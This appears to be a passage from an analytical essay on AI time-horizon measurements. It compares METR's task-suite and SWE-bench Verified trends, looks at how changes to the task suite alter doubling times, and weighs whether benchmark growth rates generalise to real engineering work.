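| AI system | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 7.2 |
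| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 1.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18.2 minutes | 5.9 minutes | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes | 1.7 |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes | 0.8 |

Horizons grew exponentially on both benchmarks, which Kwa and colleagues take as evidence for their trend. But the ratio between the two horizons was far from constant. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon rose sixfold on METR's tasks and about 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. These figures underlie the 70-day doubling time on SWE-bench Verified, which is about half the doubling time on METR's tasks.

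Suppose a forecaster had measured the ratio of 7.2 for GPT-4 and assumed it would stay the same. She would have used o1's 39-minute horizon on METR's tasks to predict a horizon of about five minutes on SWE-bench Verified, but the measured horizon was 51 minutes.

The likely cause is the annotators' underestimates of how long the easiest fixes take, which made the weaker systems' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast. If so, the result is weak evidence of how quickly AI systems were improving at open-source issues, but it shows that errors in human times don't always cancel out of the growth rate, because here the error was large for short tasks and small for long ones.

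Changing the scoring can also change the growth rate. When maintainers judged solutions to the same benchmark's issues, acceptance rates seemed to rise more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this difference was weak, but the difference is in the opposite direction from the annotators' error.

### Other kinds of work

In July 2025, Kwa and Cheng extended the analysis to other domains in a study for METR. METR describes the result as similar exponential trends with different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This supports the cancellation argument much better than SWE-bench Verified does. If AI systems' horizons differ greatly between domains but still grow at similar rates, a large difference in level is no reason to expect different growth rates.

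An older forum post, *Where's my ten minute AGI*, shows how much the level can differ between kinds of task. It describes OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, where people succeed about 73% of the time and typically take about 112 seconds. The best AI systems then managed a little over 40%, so they failed most of these two-minute tasks when their horizon on METR's suite was around an hour. In the other direction, the post gives the example of AI systems quickly finding information in texts that would take most people days to read.

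Nguyen and Fithian report that Kwa and Cheng's method did not work for questions about videos. Human time was only weakly correlated with AI success on these questions, and Kwa and Cheng concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure for them. As in the survey by Mertens and colleagues, human time predicts AI success so poorly here that a doubling time means very little.

Video therefore has no usable growth rate, so it isn't an example of slow growth. The evaluation designs that METR's staff graded in November 2026 have no usable growth rate either. A list of domains with similar doubling times leaves out work where the measure fails, which may include some of an engineer's work.

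### How new tasks changed METR's own trend

METR made a smaller change when it moved from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1. The authors and methods were largely the same, and most of the tasks were too. The growth rate still changed:

| Models released | Doubling time in 1.0 | Doubling time in 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

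(The 2019 figure for version 1.1 is less informative than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.)

The doubling times since 2023 fell because the older systems' horizons went down while the newer ones' went up. Horizons fell by 57% for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and by 35% for the original GPT-4, but rose for GPT-5, OpenAI's o3 (by 29%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (by 11%).

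The new tasks changed the growth rate because they did not change every model's horizon by the same percentage. The new horizon was 0.42 times the old one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 1.55 times the old one for GPT-5, which came out 21 months later. The ratio of new to old horizon therefore rose by a factor of 3.7, or about twofold a year. These two models are the most extreme cases. The doubling times of 165 and 131 days, which come from overlapping but not identical sets of models, imply a rise of about 1.5-fold a year.

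METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, but found this had a relatively small effect. It considers the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition". If replacing some of METR's tasks with others from the same source can change the ratio by 1.5-fold a year, a similar change between METR's tasks and an engineer's backlog would not be surprising.

These growth rates are now out of date. METR corrected a statistical mistake that affected its measurements in March 2026, and changed the task suite again in November. The November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months (110 days), which is longer than the 89 days in Time Horizon 1.1. This doesn't show that progress has slowed, because the tasks are different and most of the human times are estimates.

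The newest AI systems also strongly influence any recent trend. Lee notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which had led the chart only two months earlier. The confidence interval was too wide to tell whether progress had sped up. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at tenfold a year, but a commenter there points out that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly on the existing trend line. Kwa and colleagues originally found almost the same doubling time at both thresholds, 207 days at 50% and 204 at 80%, so a lasting difference between them would be new.

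### Why agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence

To check whether the faster growth since 2024 could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, *METR Time Horizons* looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It finds that progress on the index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic found a further acceleration. On the company's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But METR warned that the index measures easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

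The same warning applies to most of the measures that agree with METR's trend. SWE-bench Verified consists of real issues, but only those that were well specified and that a program could check. METR's suite has the same two restrictions.

Suppose that AI systems' horizons double twice a year on real work, and three times a year on benchmarks because benchmark tasks are self-contained and automatically scored. Suppose each benchmark also has its own error from its particular tasks and human completion times. Ten benchmarks might then give growth rates between 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, with an average very close to three. Their agreement would be good evidence that three is the right figure for benchmarks, but that figure would still be one doubling a year too high for real work. Another 90 benchmarks of the same kind would only bring the average closer to three.

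Benchmarks on other subjects can reveal an error that is specific to software. They can't reveal an error that every automatically scored test shares.

METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks avoids part of this problem because it varies a feature that benchmarks usually hold fixed. Among tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. But no task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The comparison therefore supports equal growth only for tasks that score 8 or below.

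### Is the gap widening?

The best argument that the trend carries over to real work is that the abilities behind it are general. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to AI systems becoming more reliable and better at reasoning, using tools and adapting to mistakes. An engineer tracing a fault through an unfamiliar program needs all of these, whether or not the result is scored automatically. An AI system that has stopped repeating a failed command should be more useful on messy work too. This would explain why Kwa and Cheng found similar trends in domains where the horizons were very different.

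On this view, differences in context, scoring and messiness make AI systems less successful at real work than on benchmarks, but don't slow their improvement. As the systems take on longer tasks, learning the code may become a smaller part of the total effort, which would narrow the gap.

The best argument against the growth rate generalising comes from how companies train AI systems. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. If companies keep putting more effort into work they can grade, AI systems will improve fastest at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. The gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work will then widen every year, so no single correction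 factor could convert benchmark horizons into horizons for real work.

Similar growth in messier and tidier benchmark tasks is compatible with both arguments, because a program can grade both kinds. The best available test is OpenAI's data on tasks that its researchers gave to agents. In the rough success curves calculated earlier from those data, the agents' 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold between March and October 2026, doubling about every five months. That is faster than METR's well-known seven-month trend, so progress on real work is not stagnating. But it is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, and at those rates the gap would almost double each year.

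At 80% success, the same curves give a doubling time of more than a year and a half, which fits Naam's claim that the gap is growing quickly. But this figure is much less reliable than the one for 50% success. If the October results had been slightly worse, as considered earlier (32% instead of 35% on the longer tasks), the doubling time for the 80% horizon would have been about six months, so progress would have looked three times as fast. The doubling time for the 50% horizon would have stayed close to five months.

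The data suggest that growth is slower in real work, but they don't establish it, because OpenAI's researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March.

OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by keeping the tasks fixed. It would draw a random sample of the tasks that researchers wanted done in March, including those they didn't delegate, and save the code as it was then. It would run each new generation of agents on the whole sample and have the same researchers judge the results without knowing which agent had produced them. It would also have to time people doing the tasks, so that the task lengths didn't depend on estimates. METR could do the same for open-source software by repeating its maintainer review each year with the same issues and reviewers, provided the newer models hadn't seen the solutions in training.

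One year might not be long enough to tell the two growth rates apart. Horizons grow tenfold in a year with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and a little over fivefold with five months. That is a difference of about a factor of two, and METR's interval for GPT-5 alone extends about that far in either direction. Using the same tasks each time would help, because much of the error from an unusually easy or hard sample of tasks cancels in the trend. The difference would be easier to see after two years, when growth would be about 100-fold compared with 28-fold.
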